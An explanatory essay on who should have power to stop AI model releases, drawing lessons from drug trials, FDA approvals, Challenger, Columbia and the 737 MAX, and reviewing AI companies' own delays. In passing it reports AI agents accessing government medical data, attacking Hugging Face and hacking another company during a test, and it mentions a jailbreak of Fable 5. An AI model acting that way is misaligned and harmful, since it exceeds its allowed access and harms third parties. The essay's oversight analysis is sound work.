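Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but he calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to decide whether a more capable model is safe enough to release. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and trailing firms have even more reason to dismiss a safety concern. Jackson adds that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, so the public can't assume that a company will share bad news promptly.

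The argument holds even if executives act in good faith. In the earlier penalty example, the firm expected to pay for less than 5% of the harm from its release, so executives who weighed only the company's own costs would release models that were bad for everyone else.

A public veto needn't replace the judgement of the company, which knows its model better than any official, because none of these proposals would let a government force a release. A model would be released only if both the company and the authority agreed. Suppose a company holds back 60 of every 100 unsafe models and an authority stops half of the rest. Then 20 get through instead of 40. But the veto is worth much less without independent evidence. If the authority only reads the company's test results and draws the same conclusions, it stops none of the remaining 40.

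### Can officials judge models well and quickly enough?

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies employ many of them. Anthropic's framework notes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests public or pooled funding, licences, and ratings for evaluators. In high-stakes cases, the best evaluators would be randomly assigned to companies so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Governments can also build expertise, as the British institute AISI showed when it found attacks by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation after OpenAI's own simulation had found none. A regulator also doesn't have to do better research than the developer if the burden of proof is on the developer.

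Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody, inside or outside government, can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case review would give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. Better staffing doesn't solve this problem. The consistent response is to refuse approval when the evidence is too poor to judge, but if the evidence is always too poor for the most capable models, the review becomes a ban on them. Sanders and Casar would welcome that outcome, while Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

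Speed is a more manageable problem. Congress can take years to pass a law, and a statute that listed particular tests would soon be outdated. Anthropic therefore proposes that an agency review which developers the rules cover at least once a year. Under Amodei's November outline, the agency would also set the thresholds. Reviews of individual models can overlap with the developer's own testing. If a review took 30 days and began three weeks before the developer finished its tests, it would add only nine days. All the leading companies would face the same delay, so none would lose its place to another. A regulator would need a faster route for security fixes, since delaying them could make people less safe.

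### Politics and capture

A president could use a blocking power to punish a company he dislikes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it took the company's models offline. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, but a secret letter without detailed reasons makes retaliation hard to rule out. Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act but accepts that its emergency power and broad rulemaking would be the easiest provisions for a hostile president to abuse.

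Political pressure can also lead an agency to approve a model it should refuse. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down, and an agency whose head he can fire might never refuse a model from a company he favours. Requiring a judge's consent protects companies only from unjustified holds. To guard against unjustified approvals, a law would need to protect the agency's head from being fired, or at least require the agency to publish the evaluators' findings and its reasons for approving a model despite them.

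Anthropic's draft requires a court order before any suspension, which could leave a dangerous model running during the case. An option in its June framework seems better. It would let the government impose provisional measures when a catastrophe is imminent, and these would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The developer would lose some sales if the government was wrong, but the government could not keep a model offline indefinitely without a court's approval.

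One worry is capture, in which regulated companies end up writing the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering". Capture usually burdens small competitors, but Anthropic's size thresholds would exempt them. The economist Alex Tabarrok also argues that capture normally happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and people are largely wary of the industry.

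A weak law is the more plausible danger, because it would let every large company claim official approval. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. It would also have let developers pay their own auditors, provided the fee did not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still be lenient. Pooled funding and random assignment of auditors would help, as would keeping state laws in force. Lotz reports that Amodei himself wrote in November that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". He also insisted that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

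### Foreign rivals and published weights

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The argument against a power to block releases is that if American developers wait for permission while Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and be no safer.

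This objection is stronger against Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait than against a power to block releases. A blocked launch, like a voluntary hold, costs mainly revenue, but the wait deliberately slows research, and repeated waits would add up. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it. Wiblin notes that China may already be able to steal the weights of American models. If so, building more capable models quickly does little for the American lead until companies secure them, and a law that made security a condition for further training would help both safety and the lead. A blocking law could also cover foreign companies' products in the domestic market, as the European law does.

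Published weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies. An authority could fine the developer and make large hosting companies remove the files, but a power to reverse releases would be close to useless. The authority would need the right to approve or refuse publication in advance, based on tests of versions that outsiders had retrained to remove the safeguards.

Even that would not reach a developer abroad, or one too small for the thresholds. A company that spent $900 million a year on research and gave its models away could stay outside Anthropic's proposed rules, however dangerous its models were. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capability as dangerous models become cheaper to train, and Congress could apply one to models with published weights from the start. A domestic veto can at best give a country time to build other defences against foreign models.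 Anthropic's framework recommends several that would help no matter who built the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing the software that hospitals and power grids rely on.

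## What bodies with stopping power have done in medicine, spaceflight and aviation

Public authorities have blocked or recalled hardly any AI models, so most of the evidence on how stopping powers work comes from older fields. Medicine, spaceflight and aviation have had bodies that could stop a dangerous trial, product or launch, and investigators have documented several of their successes and failures in detail.

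### Clinical trials and the committee that sees the results early

In a randomised drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who got what. This keeps their hopes from affecting the results, but it also means the doctors might not notice if the drug were killing patients. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results for each group while the trial is still running. The company or public agency that pays for the trial, called the sponsor, normally doesn't see these results.

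The committee can't simply stop the trial the first time the results look convincing. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the committee checks five times and stops whenever chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time. Each check gives luck another opportunity, so the chance of a false alarm at some point rises to about 14%. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and then relaxes. With five evenly spaced checks, the committee stops at check k if the result is at least

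z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

standard errors away from no difference. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In a trial with two equal groups, z is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all deaths so far. For an invented trial that runs until 200 patients have died, the boundary works out like this:

| Check | Deaths so far | z needed | Chance of such a result at that check if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that stops the trial |
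|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 35 to 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 55 to 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 75 to 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 95 to 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 115 to 85 |

Every row requires the same excess of 30 deaths in one group, even though the standard seems to loosen over time. The committee treats the boundary as a guide and can also consider side effects or results from other trials. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

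The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of such a committee finding that an accepted treatment was dangerous. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors were already prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats. As *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains, CAST compared three of these drugs with a placebo to see whether suppressing the beats reduced the risk of sudden death.

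The trial began in 1987. In April 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In their first report that year, the investigators counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. CAST had its own stopping boundaries, but that excess of 34 deaths would also have stopped the invented trial. The investigators kept testing the third drug and, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, stopped in 1992 because more patients were dying on it too.

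More patients died even though the drugs did suppress the extra beats. The beats were a surrogate endpoint, something researchers measure because they expect it to predict the outcome they care about. The trial restricted the use of flecainide for decades. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* questions whether the evidence justifies so broad a restriction, and notes that doctors switched to another class of drugs with many toxic effects of their own.

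Monitoring committees usually only recommend, and the sponsor makes the formal decision. Formally, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position. But sponsors nearly always comply, mainly because refusing would be very hard. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results would be overruling people who have, and demanding to see them could compromise the trial. The doctors running the trial would have to tell patients about the new danger, and many patients would leave. Hospital ethics boards could stop the trial at their own sites. A regulator and the lawyers of anyone harmed would later ask why the sponsor had continued.

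CAST's sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell, so complying was fairly easy. In a commercial case, the biotechnology company Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019, after an independent committee analysed the interim data and found that the trials were unlikely to succeed. Biogen gave up, at least temporarily, on a drug that it later thought might earn $18 billion a year.

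### Drug approval and the pressure of deadlines

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must provide substantial evidence that the drug works and is safe enough. The FDA therefore has a full approval right, which it lacked in 1960, when an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the FDA, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required proof that drugs work.

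By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs, and delays also harm patients. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for most new drugs was originally 12 months. Congress shortened it to 10 in 1997, with six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A missed deadline does not approve the drug, but it can put the FDA's fee income at risk. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the law's critics considered this dependence on companies' money a dangerous conflict of interest.

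In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later (14%) than other drugs (3%). The FDA pointed out errors in the study. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, the FDA's strongest, but said the FDA's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

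Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. The argument over a handful of warnings mattered because if four of the 13 had been errors, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, made the evidence on timing much firmer. It found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

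Researchers still dispute the link between deadlines and drug safety. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed it with what they considered clean data and more control variables, and found it "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the answer, though Carpenter also had a published finding to defend. Difficult drugs may cluster near the deadline because they take the longest to review, even if nobody rushes. But in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in these surges have more serious side effects.

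Deadlines clearly change when officials decide, and they probably make some decisions worse, though nobody has established by how much. The FDA began to relax its deadlines in 2008. Since 2012 it has counted the deadline for most novel drugs from the end of a 60-day check of the application, which in effect gives reviewers two more months.

### How the FDA approved aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug tested the FDA in a different way, because the company and part of the agency both wanted to rescue it. After the two trials stopped, Biogen reanalyzed the data and concluded that Study 302 showed a benefit, though the other trial did not. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, reports that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the 12 months from July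 2019. They then wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. At one point the FDA asked Biogen to move an agency-drafted paragraph into Biogen's own section of the document.

In November 2020 the FDA asked the advisers whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that FDA statistician Tristan Massie also found no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease.

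On 7 April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also took an unfavourable view of the drug, aducanumab. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider the drug under accelerated approval, which accepts a surrogate endpoint if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, which aducanumab reduced. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

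The director of the FDA's neuroscience office wrote in a memo to the advisers' chairman that staff had discussed accelerated approval earlier in the drug's development (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*). Janet Woodcock, then the acting commissioner, called the evidence "very, very solid" and noted that the advisers had never voted on accelerated approval, according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*. The FDA could have asked them to vote on it. RAPS reports that the advisers were split on whether the reduction in plaque corresponded to any mental improvement, which is close to the question that accelerated approval depended on.

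The FDA had the data and could have refused, the burden of proof was on Biogen, and nobody overruled the agency. But it changed the criterion after the evidence had failed to meet the original one. The change was lawful, and its scientific rationale was not absurd, since another drug that removes amyloid later slowed the disease modestly in a large trial. But the staff who judged the application had spent a year helping to prepare it, which must have made it harder for them to reject it.

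Three advisers resigned, according to a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. So a second body with its own criterion largely corrected the FDA's decision. The health department's inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had serious concerns about three, which the FDA had granted despite objections from reviewers or advisers. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* recommended that the FDA define when its expert council must advise on such drugs. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 with no action taken.

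### Challenger and the constraint that one manager kept waiving

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known since December 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle.

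In July 1985, after inspectors found serious damage to an O-ring, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone has dealt with a problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the review records for the flight did not mention the problem.

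Each safe flight made the next waiver seem more reasonable. The commission describes how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance. The safe flights were weak evidence that the joint was safe. Even if it had a one in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would be a 78% chance of six safe flights in a row.

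On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown. NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about 30 minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

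The engineers' evidence was inconclusive. The flight with the worst leakage had been the coldest, but gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and when NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Even so, their evidence would normally have been enough to stop the launch, because Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. But that evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which nobody could do.

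The objection also never reached the more senior managers who controlled the launch, because Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report the dispute to them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, grounded the shuttle for 32 months and created a new safety office at headquarters. In February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on so many flights that managers began treating it as a maintenance problem.

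The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers who worried about the wing had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

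NASA set up a version of this by 2005, making named engineers personally responsible for particular technical areas. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres. The authority kept its own funding and a route for taking disagreements to the top, but it was less separate than the board had wanted.

Its most public test came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Griffin overrode them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, so he was risking only the vehicle. He also worried that a delay would leave less time for later flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. The two officials recorded their objections in writing but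 did not appeal, since they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery returned safely.

One safe return proves little, as the six waivers before Challenger showed. Griffin also argued from the schedule, which the board had tried to keep out of such decisions. But the override was far better than the 1986 decision, because the person at the top knew about the objection and took responsibility for overruling it, and the press reported all this before the launch.

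### The 737 MAX and the delegated regulator

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer has to show that failures are unlikely, and the standard is stricter for failures with more serious consequences. But the FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, whose employees acted for the FAA and checked whether their own company's design met the rules. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in this programme. Delegation is decades old and has advantages, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to replace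 them. American airlines had an excellent safety record under this system.

The weak point was the information that reached the FAA. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds, which allowed it to rate such a failure as less than catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some of the FAA's own specialists did not know about the change.

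Boeing also had commercial reasons to make the system look minor. It was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, or roughly one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. China grounded the MAX the next day and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA was still saying it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so on 13 March. Although Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before it could be certified, the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe before taking it out of service.

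The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees act on its behalf, banned managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA has since been tougher. When a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped Boeing's production of the aircraft and left the cap unchanged until October 2025. But it has also begun to delegate again. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some individual aircraft, in alternate weeks.

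### What the successes had in common

The decisions differ on four points that a designer can influence:

| Decision | Who had the evidence | What happened if nobody proved anything | Schedule pressure | Cost of setting the rule or advice aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, 1989 | An outside committee | The trial continued | Low | High: patients, doctors and ethics boards could leave |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | The FDA, which had worked closely with Biogen | No sale | Moderate | Low at first: a lawful alternative was available |
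| Challenger, 1986 | The manufacturer's engineers, but not the top officials | No launch on paper, a launch in practice | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Discovery, 2006 | Everyone involved | No launch | Moderate | Public responsibility for an override |
| 737 MAX, before certification | Mostly Boeing | No certificate | High | Low: Boeing could avoid the question |
| 737 MAX, after the first crash | The FAA and Boeing | Flights continued | High | Low until the second crash |

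Putting the burden of proof on the developer is the most popular of these protections. It helps most when the evidence is thin, as it was on the night before Challenger's launch, and only if the people in the meeting don't quietly reverse it. It was not enough with aducanumab or the MAX. The CAST committee succeeded even though the trial would have continued by default, because it saw the death counts directly, had fixed stopping boundaries, and had nothing to gain from either result.

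How easily a rule could be waived seems to have mattered at least as much. Mulloy could waive a constraint that he had imposed himself, without explaining it to anyone above him. A release body could prevent this fairly easily. Someone with no responsibility for the release would grant each waiver, which would cover that release only, and whoever made the final decision would see a list of all earlier waivers of the same rule. After two or three waivers, the body would have to fix the problem or openly change the rule.

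### How well the lessons carry over to AI

A medical committee counts deaths, an outcome everyone understands. A body that judges AI models mostly has surrogates, such as refusal rates or behaviour in simulations. These may predict what the model will do in the world, but CAST showed that a plausible surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse. The CAST researchers discovered this because they also measured deaths. AI developers could do something similar in a limited release by counting blocked attempts to leave the assigned task.

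The O'Brien-Fleming method would work for this with little change. Suppose the previous model would have made 100 such attempts during the limited release, and an outside committee checks five times. The committee would stop the release if, at any check, the new model had made about 21 more attempts than expected. That means 41 attempts at the first check, when the committee expected 20, or 121 at the last. As with counts of clean runs, this assumes that the attempts are independent.

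But a boundary of this kind takes effect only after enough harm has occurred to measure. In a trial, the harm falls on a known group of patients who agreed to take part, and doctors can stop giving them the drug. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the harm could fall on people who had never heard of the model, and stopping the model's release afterwards would not undo it. For risks like that, a body has to act on weak evidence before release, as Thiokol's engineers wanted to before launch, so the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger than in most of medicine.

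AI products also change much faster. OpenAI reached GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a ten-month review like the FDA's would outlast several versions. A shorter review is possible, but the research on drug approvals suggests that a body with a launch every month would be under deadline pressure almost all the time. The body should at least record how close to the planned launch it makes each decision, and check whether approvals made close to launch turn out worse.

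It would take years to learn much from that record. Carpenter's study had 314 drugs, and the dispute about it still depended on a few cases. If a release body judges 12 models a year and one in ten is unsafe, it has a 28% chance of approving no unsafe models in its first year even if it approves everything. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the body was any good.

Near misses can partly make up for the shortage of cases, if the body treats them as evidence of danger rather than proof that the system can tolerate them. NASA saw damaged O-rings for years before it lost Challenger, and the message board used by OpenAI's agents was first seen about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, senior people either did not know about the warnings or did not understand them. An AI release body could refuse its next approval until someone outside the launch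 team has explained each near miss.

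## What AI companies' own delays and refusals show

AI companies have delayed or restricted several of their own models. Critics say they have also released others too hastily or against their own rules. These cases are more direct evidence than comparisons with drugs or aircraft, but most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies themselves, their former employees or lawsuits. Five questions make them easier to compare:

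1. Did a written criterion exist before the decision?
2. Who decided?
3. What evidence did they have?
4. What did the decision cost the company?
5. What can an outsider check?

The list includes cost because a company that delays a model it was in no hurry to sell hasn't shown that it would delay one it badly wanted to launch. "Unknown" in this table means there seems to be no public answer.

| Case | Written criterion | Who decided | Evidence | Cost to the company | What an outsider can check |
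|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee's two requests for delay, dates unknown | Unknown | The board's safety committee | Unknown | Unknown | Sworn testimony that it made them |
| OpenAI's pause of Astra work, August 2026 | Yes, for stopping but not for restarting | Presumably OpenAI's leadership | Mostly OpenAI's own cyber tests | Up to a few weeks | Announcements, release date, some results |
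| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None that required it | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability | Part of a lead of several months, by its own estimate | That most customers could not buy it |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | None published | US Commerce Department | A reported way round the safeguards | 18 days of restrictions on its newest models | The suspension and its end |
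| Meta's delay of Muse, 2026 | Unknown | Meta | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Unknown | Very little |
| Anthropic's hold on new models, disclosed November 2026 | An unpublished standard for misuse filters | Anthropic | Performance of those filters | "Costly", with no figure | Very little so far |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's leadership | About a week of tests | None, as it kept its launch date | Published ratings and press reports |
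| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, with a disputed meaning | OpenAI's leadership, after advice | Indirect tests of autonomy | None | The framework's text and a safety report |

### Delays at OpenAI

The only public account of OpenAI's safety committee holding up releases is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the Musk case. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described many other delays that the committee had caused by asking for data. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the committee had met no pushback.

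He testified under oath, so his account is stronger evidence than a company announcement. But the models, dates and reasons are still secret, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or just needed more time to finish its review. Management may have raised no objection because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that management didn't mind. No public case shows whether the committee could hold back a model that Altman was determined to launch.

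OpenAI's pause of work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is better documented. The Critical level that prompted it had been in the company's framework for more than a year. Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI on most other points, cites the pause as an example of the framework still being in effect. OpenAI also paused before it had confirmed the danger, which the framework did not clearly require.

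OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause, and reserved the strongest cyber features for trusted testers. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop but specified no safeguards for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to work out during the pause when work could restart and when the model could go on sale.

The cost of the pause is hard to estimate because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. If it had planned to launch in mid-August, it lost a few weeks of sales, but if it had always planned on September, the pause may have taken up only some researchers' time. It's also unclear how much the criterion contributed to the pause, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks earlier and the company had to secure its research systems regardless of its framework.

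Outsiders can check the restriction on cyber features more easily than the pause. Anyone with access to the public version can ask it for help with an advanced attack and see whether it refuses.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners, mainly so they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's safety report on the model stated that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. thezvi, who reviewed the current version of that policy, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy does let the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto big advances in capability, but there is no public sign that any of them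 used a veto here.

Anthropic first had models of this class in February but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic at the campaign group Encode AI, Amodei estimated that by waiting Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi, reproduces the reply in full.

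The hold was probably shorter than four months. Any developer needs some time to test a new model, and Anthropic did not announce this one until April, so perhaps only half of that time was a delay beyond an ordinary launch. How much Anthropic gave up also depends on what else prevented a wider release. thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei lists were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. For example, if a company doesn't have enough servers to offer a large model to everyone, it gives up less than it appears to by restricting the model to a few partners.

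Even so, this is probably the clearest case of a developer giving up sales for safety. Customers knew that selected companies were using the model, but they couldn't buy it themselves. However, according to Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter by a software engineer, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A restricted release protects the public only if the partners' access is secure.

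Amodei also mentions in his reply a safeguard that costs Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models. The filters aren't a delay, but they do well on the fifth question because any biologist can test them with a harmless request. Similar restrictions could help a developer that wants credit for restraint, since outsiders can check a restriction on a product they use much more easily than a change to a schedule they have never seen.

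### Fable 5 and Muse

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the Commerce Department's order, not by choice. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security was responsible for the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

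Amazon had reported the jailbreak that apparently worried the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that the technique had produced only routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier is an automated filter that judges whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic expects it to stop about 99% of attempts to use the technique, according to Search Engine Journal. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model.

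This was a fix for one technique, so outsiders can't judge from it how well Fable resists others. The government published no general standard that Fable had to meet before it could return, and no law gave the Commerce Department a general power to approve AI models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, nevertheless wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

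The suspension is the easiest of these holds to verify. Anthropic published the time the order arrived, the models became unavailable, and they returned after a dated letter lifted the controls. But this record doesn't establish whether the suspension was justified, and the only detailed account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the models restored.

According to the news outlet ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay as a reason to doubt that the industry needed to slow down together. The previous month, Meta had acknowledged that a Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists among the year's incidents. Meta blamed a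 misconfiguration by the outside tester, which had let the model onto the internet. The delay may have been a response to that incident, but no public evidence confirms this. Without a criterion, a date or a test result, the delay is weak evidence that Meta would hold back a dangerous model. Zuckerberg's use of the delay is also a reason for caution about such claims, because a company that can point to its own restraint has a better argument against regulation.

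### Anthropic's two delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced two separate delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and several headlines treated them as one. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited the internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

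The other delay was to pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic moved its start for the next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment methods, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. WPXI reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The delay will probably push back a future launch, but it isn't a hold on a release, because there is no model yet to release or to judge against a criterion. Scripps News reports the two delays separately, but the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the market's reaction to a pause in "release", although most of the article is about training.

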